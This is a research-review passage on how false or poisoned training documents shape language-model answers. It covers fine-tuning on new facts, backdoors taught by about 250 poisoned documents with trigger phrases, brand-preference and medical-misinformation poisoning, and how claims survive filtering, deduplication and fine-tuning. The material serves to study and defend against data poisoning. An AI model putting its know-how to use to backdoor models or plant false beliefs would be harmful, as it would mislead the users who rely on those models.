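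Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal about the specific question. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they found a feature whose activity before the answer partly predicted whether the answer would be wrong. Its score was 73 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, so it would miss many wrong answers. Refusals can also depend on more than knowledge. Another article on the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that asking a Claude Haiku model to play a preschool child activated its "I don't know" features, even though the model could normally answer the question.

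Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Llama 3.1, with weaker effects. All the named models here date from 2024, and it is still unknown whether current models rely on the same circuit.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

If fine-tuning can teach a model to decline questions, it might also teach a model to guess. By 2023, several researchers had suggested that this happens when the fine-tuning data contains facts the model doesn't know, because the model then practises giving answers that have no basis in what it has learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the idea on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

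They asked the model each question 170 times, using ten different sets of worked examples, and classed the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized question sets with different proportions of unknown facts. All the facts were true, so the experiment tests the effect of unfamiliar facts rather than false ones.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. It did best on a separate set of questions after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving the unknown examples out of the data made almost no difference. Accuracy fell with longer training. After 50 epochs on unknown facts alone, accuracy on other facts that the base model had reliably known was 55.8 percent, down from 95.6 percent at the earlier stopping point.

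Across all the question sets, a simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (percent) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the whole set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. Learning unknown facts that make up half of the set therefore lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Accuracy also fell, though less steeply, on kinds of facts that the fine-tuning did not cover. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general behaviour of answering without a basis.

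In a further test, they replaced the answers to all the unknown questions with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the original model answered every test question and got 43 percent right and 57 percent wrong. The new model answered 58.7 percent of the questions and got 61.8 percent of those right, so it got 36 percent of all questions right and 22 percent wrong. Ordinary scoring, which counts only correct answers, would favour the original model, which guesses more. Subtracting a point for each error would give the original model −14 per hundred questions and the new model +14.

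Later work found that the mixture of facts matters as well as the number. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, gave small models biographies of invented people with four kinds of facts, such as university and year of birth. When every example of one kind was new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Even a few new facts did considerable damage if no known facts of the same kind were mixed in. The fine-tuned models also paid less attention to the person's name when answering. Adding a few known facts near the end of training largely restored attention and accuracy.

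In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model learns to guess. They repeated the experiment with newer open models and again found a drop in accuracy of about 15 percentage points on facts the models had known. In one comparison, they let fine-tuning change only some of the weights.

| Weights that fine-tuning could change | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
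|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

The damage occurs only when the model learns the new facts, which still leaves several possible causes. To separate them, Kaplan and colleagues varied the names in an artificial set of facts. Invented names that resembled real ones caused forgetting that rose sharply with the number of new facts. For example, after learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made errors about real cities such as Milan. Random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. If the model were learning a habit of guessing, the names should have made no difference.

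This suggests interference between similar subjects, the same kind that made the model name the Skerrin lighthouse's designer in answers about Varness. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities during fine-tuning, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. Gekhman worked on both studies, so the later explanation also revises his own earlier one.

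These errors therefore give little support to the view that wrong answers come from missing knowledge, because the model had answered the questions correctly before learning about something else disrupted its answers. The experiments used thousands of new facts and trained the models on them repeatedly, so the results don't show that one page could have the same effect.

### When an association steers the guess

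Guesses are rarely random. When Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed a paper for Karpathy, it chose a famous one from his own field. A false page could influence a guess in the same way, since even a weak association learned from the page that names Rudd might lead a model to choose that surname over many others.

The singleton bound concerns how often a model is wrong, not which wrong answer it gives, so it has no bearing on this objection. The model would get the keeper's name wrong with or without the false page, but the page might lead it to give every user the name Rudd. Without the page, users might receive dozens of different names, and many would notice the inconsistency.

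There is good evidence that associations can cause errors even when a model has the relevant knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. They asked models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families 2,925 such questions, without web access. In the condition that depended most on recall, the models answered between 2.5 and 37.2 percent of the questions wrongly, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of these cases, the model gave the deciding fact correctly when asked for it separately.

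Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations from pretraining that override the details of the question. Their mathematical model adds little support because it assumes that the question does not change the relative weight of the two candidates, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The separate questions are better evidence because they rule out simple ignorance, but they can't show where an association came from. The associations in this study are presumably common ones rather than ones learned from a single page.

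Asking a model the same question many times helps to distinguish guesses spread evenly across names from guesses steered toward one name. Suppose a model names Moss in 30 of 100 answers about who designed the Skerrin lighthouse. That alone is weak evidence of a specific link between Moss and Skerrin, because Moss might be the model's usual guess for lighthouse designers. The same question can be asked about other obscure lighthouses, including invented ones. If Moss appears in only 2 of 100 answers about those, the model has a specific link between Moss and Skerrin, while a rate of 30 in 100 for every lighthouse suggests a general guess.

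Even this comparison could mislead in both directions. A specific link between Moss and Skerrin might come from a true page about a pier that Moss built there. And a false page could make Moss more likely for every lighthouse through priming, so the comparison would miss its effect. The most reliable test is to train the model twice on the same data in the same order, once with the false page and once with a harmless page in its place, and compare the probability of Moss. Because a single page has a small effect, researchers would need to repeat this with several pages or training runs. They could avoid most of the computation by starting from a partly trained model, as Chang and colleagues did with their invented passages, but doing so for every suspicious answer from a large model would still be impractical.

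## Does the number of false documents matter, or their share of the data?

Suppose fifty web pages, each 600 tokens long, credit Moss with the Skerrin lighthouse. They make up five millionths of a training set of 6 billion tokens, but only five billionths of a set of 6 trillion. If their share of the data determines what the model learns, the larger set would need 50,000 such pages for the same effect. If their number does, fifty would have the same effect in both sets, and false documents would not lose influence as training sets grow.

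Because models forget, the share of false documents should matter once exposures are far enough apart. Chang and colleagues estimated that models trained with large batches lose the whole gain from an exposure within 22 to 295 billion tokens. Fifty pages spread through 6 trillion tokens would be about 120 billion tokens apart on average, so their effects might never add up.

Share can also mean a share of the pages that answer the same question. Three pages name Airey and one names Moss, so Moss's share is a quarter. Adding unrelated text to the training set lowers each page's share of the whole but doesn't change this fraction.

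### The experiments with 250 documents

The best evidence that the absolute number matters comes from research on data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, from 12 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents through the data to teach a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Here the behaviour was writing gibberish.

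The researchers measured the backdoor by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probability to a text's tokens. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the backdoor failed with 100.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. If share had been decisive, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

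A larger model learns more from each exposure, which might have offset the effect of its extra training text in this result. To test this, the researchers also trained the models with 600 million and 2 billion weights on half and on twice the usual amount of data. The backdoor worked about equally well, so the amount of other text had little effect by itself, at least over this fourfold range.

In a second experiment, which held model size constant, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Runs that had processed the same number of poisoned examples had similar success rates, even though the share of poisoned text varied from 0.1 to 5 percent. The model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, possibly because learning the switch takes a certain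 number of separate updates. Similarly, in the fine-tuning of a Llama chat model with 8 billion weights, increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned ones needed to create a backdoor.

These findings are compatible with the forgetting estimates because the exposures were fairly close together. In pretraining, the smallest model processed one of the 250 documents about every 50 million tokens, and the largest about every billion tokens. At the forgetting rate Chang and colleagues estimated for a model with 7 billion weights, and assuming batches of 4 million tokens, about 75 percent of a gain would remain after the shorter gap and 44 percent after the longer one. Making the gap twenty times as long thus reduces what remains by less than half, and the larger model probably starts with a larger gain.

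In a training set of 6 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 24 billion tokens apart, much farther than in any of these experiments. It could be that the number of documents matters most at the sizes Souly and colleagues tested, but that their share of the data becomes important in much larger training sets.

### Why a trigger phrase is easier to teach than a false fact

A trigger is normally a string that ordinary text doesn't contain, so nothing else in the training data contradicted the 250 documents. A false fact often contradicts true statements in the data, so 250 documents would presumably be far too few to change a model's answer about the capital of France.

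The required response was also easy to produce, since almost any gibberish counted as a success. A model that has learned a false fact must produce one particular name when a user rephrases the question. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says the result applies to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more documents.

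The closest factual equivalent to a trigger is a claim about a subject that no other page mentions, such as the keeper of the Skerrin lighthouse in 1902. If many pages named Rudd as the keeper and none named Pell, the effect might well depend on the number of those pages rather than their share of the data.

When the training data also contains true text on the subject, there is some evidence that the share of false documents matters more than their number. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), a study of how language models learn clinical information, examined medical claims that lack scientific support. In OLMo and Alpaca models, the tendency to repeat such a claim correlated more strongly with the proportion of documents supporting it than with the number of supporting documents. This is only a correlation, and claims that most documents support may differ in other ways, such as being more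 plausible.

### Brand preferences and medical falsehoods

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested statements that compete with others. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text that included claims favouring one company's products over a rival's, such as Citroen's cars over Renault's. They checked how often a model gave new sentences favouring that company a higher probability than the same sentences with the names swapped.

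The claims made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 percent of the tokens, and the amount of training text grew with model size. Some of the larger models were therefore trained on about as many biased tokens as a smaller one, although those tokens were a tenth as large a share of their data. The table pairs these models. The token counts follow from the study's ratio of about 40 training tokens per weight. Each shift is the increase in percentage points over a model of the same size trained without the claims.

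| Biased tokens, approximate | Smaller model (share) | Shift | Larger model (share) | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 65 million (0.01%) | 9.5 | 709 million (0.001%) | 11.1 |
| 560,000 | 150 million (0.01%) | 16.0 | 1.3 billion (0.001%) | 11.2 |
| 2.7 million | 65 million (0.1%) | 18.6 | 709 million (0.01%) | 17.6 |
| 5.6 million | 150 million (0.1%) | 20.1 | 1.3 billion (0.01%) | 18.7 |

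In three of the four pairs, the shifts are within two points of each other despite the tenfold difference in share. But when the share stays at 0.001 percent, the shift rises from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. This suggests that the number of documents matters for competing claims too, but the evidence is weak. The larger model in each pair has about ten times as many weights, which may offset the smaller share. The claims are also opinions, and ordinary web text probably includes both sides, so it contradicts them less than it would a falsehood about a well-known fact.

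Alber and colleagues (2025), writing in *Nature Medicine*, trained models on altered copies of the Pile, a public training set. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, they first replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the information on a chosen medical topic with false material. The models repeated more misinformation about that topic. They also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the false material did not cover, an effect that resembles priming.

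The researchers then reduced the false text to as little as 0.001 percent of the training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions still rose by 4.8 percent at this level, on prompts meant to provoke them. If that is a relative increase, 100 harmful answers would become about 105. TechSpot reports that over 7 percent of answers at this level contained incorrect information, but that figure includes any errors the model would have made without the false text. Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the altered models, according to NYU Langone, the researchers' institution.

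A dose of 0.001 percent is about six times the share that 250 documents had in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. In a training set of 2 trillion tokens, it comes to 20 million tokens. Alber and colleagues estimated that it would take 40,000 false articles to have a similar effect on a model trained on a set of that size. Their estimate scales the dose with the training set, so it assumes that the share matters. If the number matters instead, far fewer articles might be enough. The reported results compare doses rather than training sets of different sizes, so they can't show which matters.

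### What remains after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model into a chat assistant could remove a false association learned in pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them, first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones.

In one experiment, the researchers taught models false comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas, without any trigger. They wrote 50 questions for each comparison and kept 10 for testing. After both fine-tuning steps, these models still favoured the false answers more often than models trained without the false comparisons. The largest model's response to a user described Texas as slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both states.

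The poisoned text in this experiment made up 0.1 percent of the training data, or 100 million tokens. It covered 100 comparisons, half factual and half about products. If the researchers divided the text evenly, each comparison had about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 pages of 600 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also found an effect that survived fine-tuning when the share was 0.001 percent, but below 0.1 percent they tested only a trigger that makes the model produce gibberish, so their study doesn't show that a false fact would survive at the lower share. All their models trained on the same amount of text, so the study also can't show whether the number of false documents or their share matters.

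Fine-tuning removed more of the effect in the experiments by Graf and colleagues. At the highest dose, the shift in brand preference fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. The larger models learned the preference at least as well in pretraining but showed less of it after fine-tuning. The test measures only which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability to, so the association may still be in the weights and reappear under a different prompt.

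### From the web to the training data

A false statement on the web affects pretraining only if it gets into the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this happens for statements in the comment sections of web pages. They ran a simulation on stored copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and processed the pages with the tools used for Olmo 3.

Comments appeared on 3.4 percent of the pages. When test statements replaced existing comments, 71.9 percent of the statements remained after the software reduced the page to plain text. Of these pages, 28.8 percent passed filtering rules about features such as length and repetition, 40.4 percent of those passed a check for English, and 47.1 percent of the remaining pages passed a quality classifier. Multiplying all five figures gives 0.13 percent, the estimated share of archived pages with a comment that would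 reach the training set. A statement already in a comment on an archived page has about a 4 percent chance of reaching the training set.

These filters do not check whether a statement is true. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2 percent of the time, and pages with test statements passed 5.5 percent of the time, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Filtering therefore reduces the number of false statements in the training data mainly by reducing the amount of text. The estimate applies to one developer's filters, and other filters may keep more or less text.

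### How one claim becomes many exposures

Developers also remove duplicates, but they compare wording rather than claims. The simplest method computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. Changing a single word changes the fingerprint, so this removes only exact copies. Other methods look for near-copies by comparing short sequences of words:

similarity = sequences found in both texts / distinct sequences found in either text

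The sentence "Moss designed the lighthouse at Skerrin in 1871" and a copy that changes the year to 1872 share five of their seven distinct three-word sequences, a similarity of 0.71. Changing one word in a full page would lower the similarity much less, and the program would probably identify the page as a copy. But "The Skerrin lighthouse was the work of Moss" shares no three-word sequence with the original, so its similarity is 0 even though it makes the same claim about the designer. Such retellings therefore stay in the data as separate exposures.

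Deduplication can even make a false claim more common than a true one that originally outnumbered it. In an invented example, thirty websites copy the same encyclopedia entry naming Airey, while three bloggers tell the story about Moss in their own words. Deduplication reduces the thirty copies to one but keeps all three blog posts, so the false claim ends up in three documents and the true claim in one.

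Graf and colleagues removed duplicate documents, which did not change how many of their test statements survived. They also had a language model rewrite pages in the style of Wikipedia, as some developers do to improve their training text. The claims about companies survived the rewriting in 65.3 percent of documents, while gibberish of the kind used for backdoors survived in only 1.2 percent. A false claim in ordinary prose is thus much more likely to survive rewriting than the artificial text used in many poisoning experiments. If a developer keeps both the original page and the rewritten one, the model is trained on a surviving claim an extra time.

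### Whether larger models retain rare items better

The larger models that Souly and colleagues trained needed no more documents than the smaller ones, even though they processed far more other text. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In a small model, updates from common text undo what the model learned from a rare example before the next rare example arrives. A larger model has enough capacity to learn the common text thoroughly. That text then produces only weak updates, so what the model learns from rare examples can accumulate.

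In their mathematical version, a model learns features in order of utility:

utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature reduces the error on it

Suppose one task makes up 90 percent of the data and has three features that reduce its error by 1, 0.25 and 0.1. A rare task makes up the other 10 percent and has one feature, which reduces its error by 1. Multiplying each reduction by its task's share of the data gives utilities of 0.9, 0.225 and 0.09 for the common task and 0.1 for the rare one. A model with room for two features learns nothing about the rare task. A model with room for three also learns the rare task's feature, because its utility is higher than that of the common task's third feature.

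Huang and colleagues added two artificial tasks to the pretraining data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them. The models did worse when training supplied 100 examples every 100 batches than when it supplied one in every batch, even though the total number was the same. The researchers also compared the updates from ordinary text with the direction that one of the tasks required. The average cosine similarity was 0.10 in a model with 20 million weights and almost zero in one with a billion, so ordinary text interfered less with the task in the larger model.

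This explanation applies to rare items whether they are true or false, so a larger model should also be better at retaining a rare falsehood that no other text contradicts, such as the claim that Rudd was the keeper. The prediction is less clear for Moss, because a larger model should also be better at retaining the pages that name Airey. In the theory, a model with enough room can learn every task because each has its own separate directions. But Airey and Moss are rival answers to the same question, and having more room doesn't determine which one the model gives.

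The experiments also included nothing that appeared only once. Even the rarest task appeared about once every ten batches, or some 5,000 times in a full training run. Each task also followed a rule that the model could learn from many different examples, whereas a model can't work out an arbitrary name from other pages. Huang and colleagues caution that extremely rare tasks might behave differently.

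### What the counts imply for one document

Even if the effect depends on the absolute number of documents, one is far fewer than these experiments needed to create a backdoor. A hundred documents were too few, even with no true text competing against the backdoor. The effect appeared somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, so it is not proportional to their number, and dividing it by 250 would not give the effect of one. A single document may still shift some probabilities without producing visible gibberish, but none of these experiments measured a change that small.

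The results undermine the argument that a false page is too small a share of a huge training set to matter. The page that names Moss makes up one ten-billionth of the 6 trillion training tokens, but it is one of only four pages that name the lighthouse's designer. Its share of those four pages matters only if the model retains what they state, and models usually need more than four exposures to learn an ordinary fact.

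A person who finds one false page also can't assume that the model was trained on its claim only once. Other sites may have retold the story, and a developer's software may have rewritten the page.

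## When does a learned falsehood decide an answer?

If a model has learned both that Airey designed the Skerrin lighthouse and, falsely, that Moss did, either name can appear in its answers. People who worry about false training data sometimes say that a falsehood can "dominate" a model's answers or surface "unpredictably", but both words are ambiguous. In a weak sense, Moss dominates if it is the most likely answer to one direct question. In a stronger sense, it is also the most likely answer when users reword the question, and it affects tasks that never ask who the designer was. "Unpredictably" may mean only that sampling picks the name at random, at a rate anyone can measure by repeating the question. It may also mean that a small change in wording alters the rate, or that answers to a direct question show little about what the model does in other tasks.

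Researchers have studied all of these by teaching models falsehoods, usually with 100 to 40,000 false texts per claim. Their experiments show how a learned falsehood behaves, but they don't show that a model can learn one from a single text.

### The lead of one answer over another

Suppose Airey and Moss are the only possible answers and each name is one token. The lead of the true answer is the difference between the two log probabilities:

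lead = log P(Airey) − log P(Moss)

With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat, and a lead of 1 nat makes Airey about 2.7 times as likely as Moss. Because the two probabilities add up to 1,

P(Moss) = 1 / (1 + e^lead)

Sampling at a temperature other than 1 divides the lead by the temperature.

| Lead of the true answer | Most likely answer | Moss at temperature 1 | Moss at temperature 0.5 |
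|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nats | Airey | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 nats | Airey | 37.8% | 26.9% |
| −0.5 nats | Moss | 62.2% | 73.1% |

A rewording that cuts Airey's lead from 3 nats to 0.5 raises the share of sampled answers that give the false name, Moss, from about 5 percent to 38 percent, while greedy decoding still gives Airey. If the lead then fell by one more nat, greedy decoding would always give Moss, although Moss's share of sampled answers would rise only to 62 percent.

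Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a hidden change of this kind in two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They trained the models on text that included 999 false statements about the capitals of several countries. Neither model wrote a false capital in response to any of 55 prompts. But the probability of the false answer's first token was about 13 percent in both, compared with less than 1 percent in models trained on true statements.

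The researchers also varied the number of false statements per country while keeping 465 true ones. With 100 false statements, which made up 18 percent of the statements about that country's capital, the smaller model gave the false capital 17 percent of the two capitals' combined score. With 1,000, which made up 68 percent, the model gave the false capital 61 percent. This roughly fits the assumption that a model gives competing answers about as often as they appeared in training, although the model had also learned the true capitals in its original pretraining. A share of 61 percent is a lead of less than half a nat for the false capital.

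### From a direct answer to a decision

A false answer to a direct question matters more if the model also relies on it in other tasks. To test whether models do this, Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements for each target country, such as "the capital of France is Berlin." For comparison, they trained the same models on true statements in the same positions. Exposure to the false statements was very high. In the two smallest models, false text made up about 35 percent of the training tokens, and training went through it three times.

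The models then played a guessing game with eight cities, including the true and false capitals of a country. The model never sees all eight together. A program asks it seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities. Each city has its own pattern of seven answers that would be correct if it were the capital, and any two patterns differ in four places. The program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers, so one wrong answer cannot change an otherwise correct result.

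The table gives percentages. The first column of figures shows how often, after false training, the false capital scored higher than the true one in direct tests. The other columns compare the game results after true and false training.

| Model | False capital, direct test | False capital picked in game, true → false training | True capital picked in game, true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
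| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

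The models favored the false capital in at least 95.8 percent of the direct tests, but false picks in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. When the researchers retested six models with four times as many false statements, the effect grew in all six, but false picks still did not exceed 19.6 percent.

Part of this gap comes from how the two tests are scored. The direct test records only which capital leads, so even a lead of half a nat counts as a win. In the game, by contrast, only four questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the false capital usually needs three of those answers to win. In the smallest model, the answer to a single separating question favoured the false capital on 42 percent of boards. If the four answers were independent, three or more would favour it about 21 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the program picked it. The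 scoring could therefore explain the drop from 42 to 21 percent in this model. The larger drop, from 100 to 42 percent, comes from asking about the capital in a different form.

Training on the falsehood also caused errors other than picking the false capital. Gemma-2-9B picked the true capital 26.4 points less often but the false one only 10.3 points more often. Some of the model's answers may fit the true capital and others the false one, and together they can match the pattern of a third city most closely. Counting only how often the model picks the false capital would miss these errors.

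False training can change a model's decisions even when the model still passes the direct test. With 500 false statements per country, the two smallest models each still gave the true capital the higher score in 15 of 33 cases. False training changed the smallest model's pick from the true capital to the false one on 63 boards, and 26 of those boards came from the cases it had passed. For the next larger model, the figure was 12 of 18. Two models trained only on true statements differed in this way on an average of 3 boards at the smallest size and 1.5 at the next. In the cases that the smallest model passed, the true capital's average lead had shrunk from 18.4 nats per token to 0.15. For a one-token name, a lead of 0.15 leaves the false answer with 46 percent of the two answers' combined probability.

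Falsehoods carried over into other tasks much more readily in *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 synthetic documents for each false fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The documents were about 500 tokens long and imitated news articles, textbooks and academic papers from a world in which the claim was true. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F rather than 350 °F. The researchers then gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Its responses mostly followed the false facts, except those that blatantly contradicted basic knowledge.

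Document variety probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single text, the model did about as well on direct questions but used the claim much less when answering indirect ones. Tian and Rizoiu built their statements from only five sentence templates. Fifty websites that retell the story about Moss in different settings may therefore affect a model's other answers more than fifty close paraphrases of one page, even if both make Moss the answer to a direct question. The models, facts and tasks also differed between the studies, so the comparison isn't exact.

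### How wording and format change the answer

The same rewording of a question can make one model more likely to answer with a learned falsehood and another less likely. Tian and Rizoiu taught three models false capitals for 12 countries, with 128 false statements each, then asked for the capitals in two ways. The table shows how many of the 12 answers gave the false capital.

| Request | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
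|---|---|---|---|
| Name the city | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| Write one factual sentence | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Someone who tested Qwen only with the sentence request would conclude that it had not learned the false capitals. A scoring rule that accepted only a bare city name would also have excluded 5 of Llama's 6 false answers, because those were full sentences. These results don't show which model families are more sensitive to wording, because each model was trained only once, and Qwen completed plain text while the others used a chat format.

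Comparing the probabilities of the true and false names doesn't reliably predict which one a model will give. In 10 of the 17 cases in which Llama gave a false capital, the true one had the higher score. One possible reason is that the score averages log probabilities over the tokens of a name. Suppose the true name has two tokens with probabilities 0.2 and 1, and the false name is a single token with a probability of 0.4. The true name then has the higher score, equivalent to a probability of 0.45 per token against 0.4, but greedy decoding picks the false name because its first token is more probable.

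A falsehood can also appear when a model writes down an intermediate step. Tian and Rizoiu asked about the currency or continent of a country's capital, without naming the city. When they requested only the answer, the 1.5-billion-weight models gave the currency or continent of the false capital for 1 of 231 questions. When they asked the models to name the capital first, this happened for 63. For France, one model answered euro when asked only for the answer, but when asked to name the capital first, it named London and then answered pound sterling.

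A model can answer the short question from what it has learned about France, without using the capital. But once it has written "London", it predicts the currency from text that includes that word. Only four questions passed all the researchers' checks that the model knew the other facts involved, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

The language of the question also matters. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) taught Qwen models false answers in English and tested them in English and Russian. Correct answers became less common in both languages. In English the models increasingly gave the false answer they had learned, while in Russian more of their answers matched neither the true nor the false one.

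The purpose of a question can affect whether a model uses a learned falsehood in its answer. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as false when they asked it to find the error in a text.

### What remains of a false story

Most false pages contain more than one claim, and a model may learn some of them without the others. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people for a range of fire-related offences and charged 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts falsely claimed that the police had arrested more than 180 people for arson.

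Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on 100 passages from the misleading posts, which made up 1.76 percent of its 256,000 training tokens. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the passages or on neutral text. They repeated each type of training three times and gave every model 12 prompts about the fires, none of which contained the false claim. In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the misleading posts said police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after corrected training and 1 after neutral training.

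The three runs produced 5, 2 and 8 of the 15 false answers. The runs differed only in random choices such as the selection of background text. Two models trained on the same false passages can therefore differ considerably in how often they repeat the claim.

Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others said that police had arrested 13 or 133 people, so a search for 183 would miss more than half of the false claims. The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts the models had learned the story from. When the passages described arrests for arson, the claim that police had made such arrests appeared in 7 of 12 answers if the passages used the number 24 and in 8 of 12 if they used 183. The claim never appeared when the passages described charges instead, whichever number they used.

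A false number can also affect a model's decisions when the model doesn't repeat it exactly. The researchers asked how many people police had charged over deliberate fires, for which the correct answer was 24, then checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100. As training on the false posts continued, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48. Of those 22 replies, 15 changed to 133, which is still above both limits, and wrong results across the two checks rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The posts do not explain all of these errors, since models trained on neutral text also moved towards 133 and ended with 68 wrong results. Models given corrected training ended with 48, but no model ended up giving the correct number.

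### Challenges and corrections

Asking a model to reconsider may not correct a learned falsehood. When Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had recently been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, false answers fell only slightly. The models also mostly kept to the false claim while a second model argued against it for four turns. Longer reasoning did not consistently help either. In one case, the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350 °F, but its final answer was still 450 °F.

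Plausible claims were the hardest to dislodge, while models often dropped claims like the inverse cube law when challenged. On most tests, the probability a model gave to a false claim before training explained nearly 60 percent of the variation in how well it learned the claim. The attribution to Moss is plausible by this standard. But models usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to learn even plausible claims, so the persistence of those claims is weak evidence about one that appears only once in the training data.

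*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also finds that training can make models resist correction. After two rebuttals, the trained models maintained a false fact in 47 to 55 percent of conversations, compared with 0.6 percent for the original model. The false fact was in a marked part of the prompt, so this is only indirect evidence about facts a model must recall from its weights.

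Supplying the right information works better than asking a model to think again. When Tian and Rizoiu explained in the prompt how the legal categories differ, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on the false bushfire posts made claims about arson arrests, though three still gave a wrong number of charges.

Developers can instead train the model further on true statements. Tian and Rizoiu first trained a Qwen model on data in which they had replaced every true statement about certain capitals with a false one, then corrected it with true statements. After the correction, the true capital won 96 to 100 percent of direct comparisons. But the model picked it in 10.8 percent of games, slightly less than the 12.5 percent expected by chance. A model that received the same correction without first learning the false capitals picked the true capital in 88.4 percent of games.

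The false capitals had mostly gone, since the program picked them on only 25 of 825 boards, but the model's yes-or-no answers had become almost random. Training the model on false statements and then correcting it seems to have damaged its ability to answer this kind of question about those countries. In a separate experiment that kept the true statements alongside the false ones, the corrected model still picked the true capital in 82.7 percent of games. Ordinary training data is closer to this second case, because true pages remain alongside the false ones.

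### What changes inside the model

Churina and colleagues found that learning a falsehood mostly led models to replace one confident answer with another, rather than become less certain. They trained Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights on text about 52 facts and varied how much of it was false. The models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time when a tenth of the text was false, 27 to 33 percent when half was, and more than 55 percent when nearly all of it was. The share of answers that matched neither the true nor the false version stayed mostly between 25 and 35 percent.

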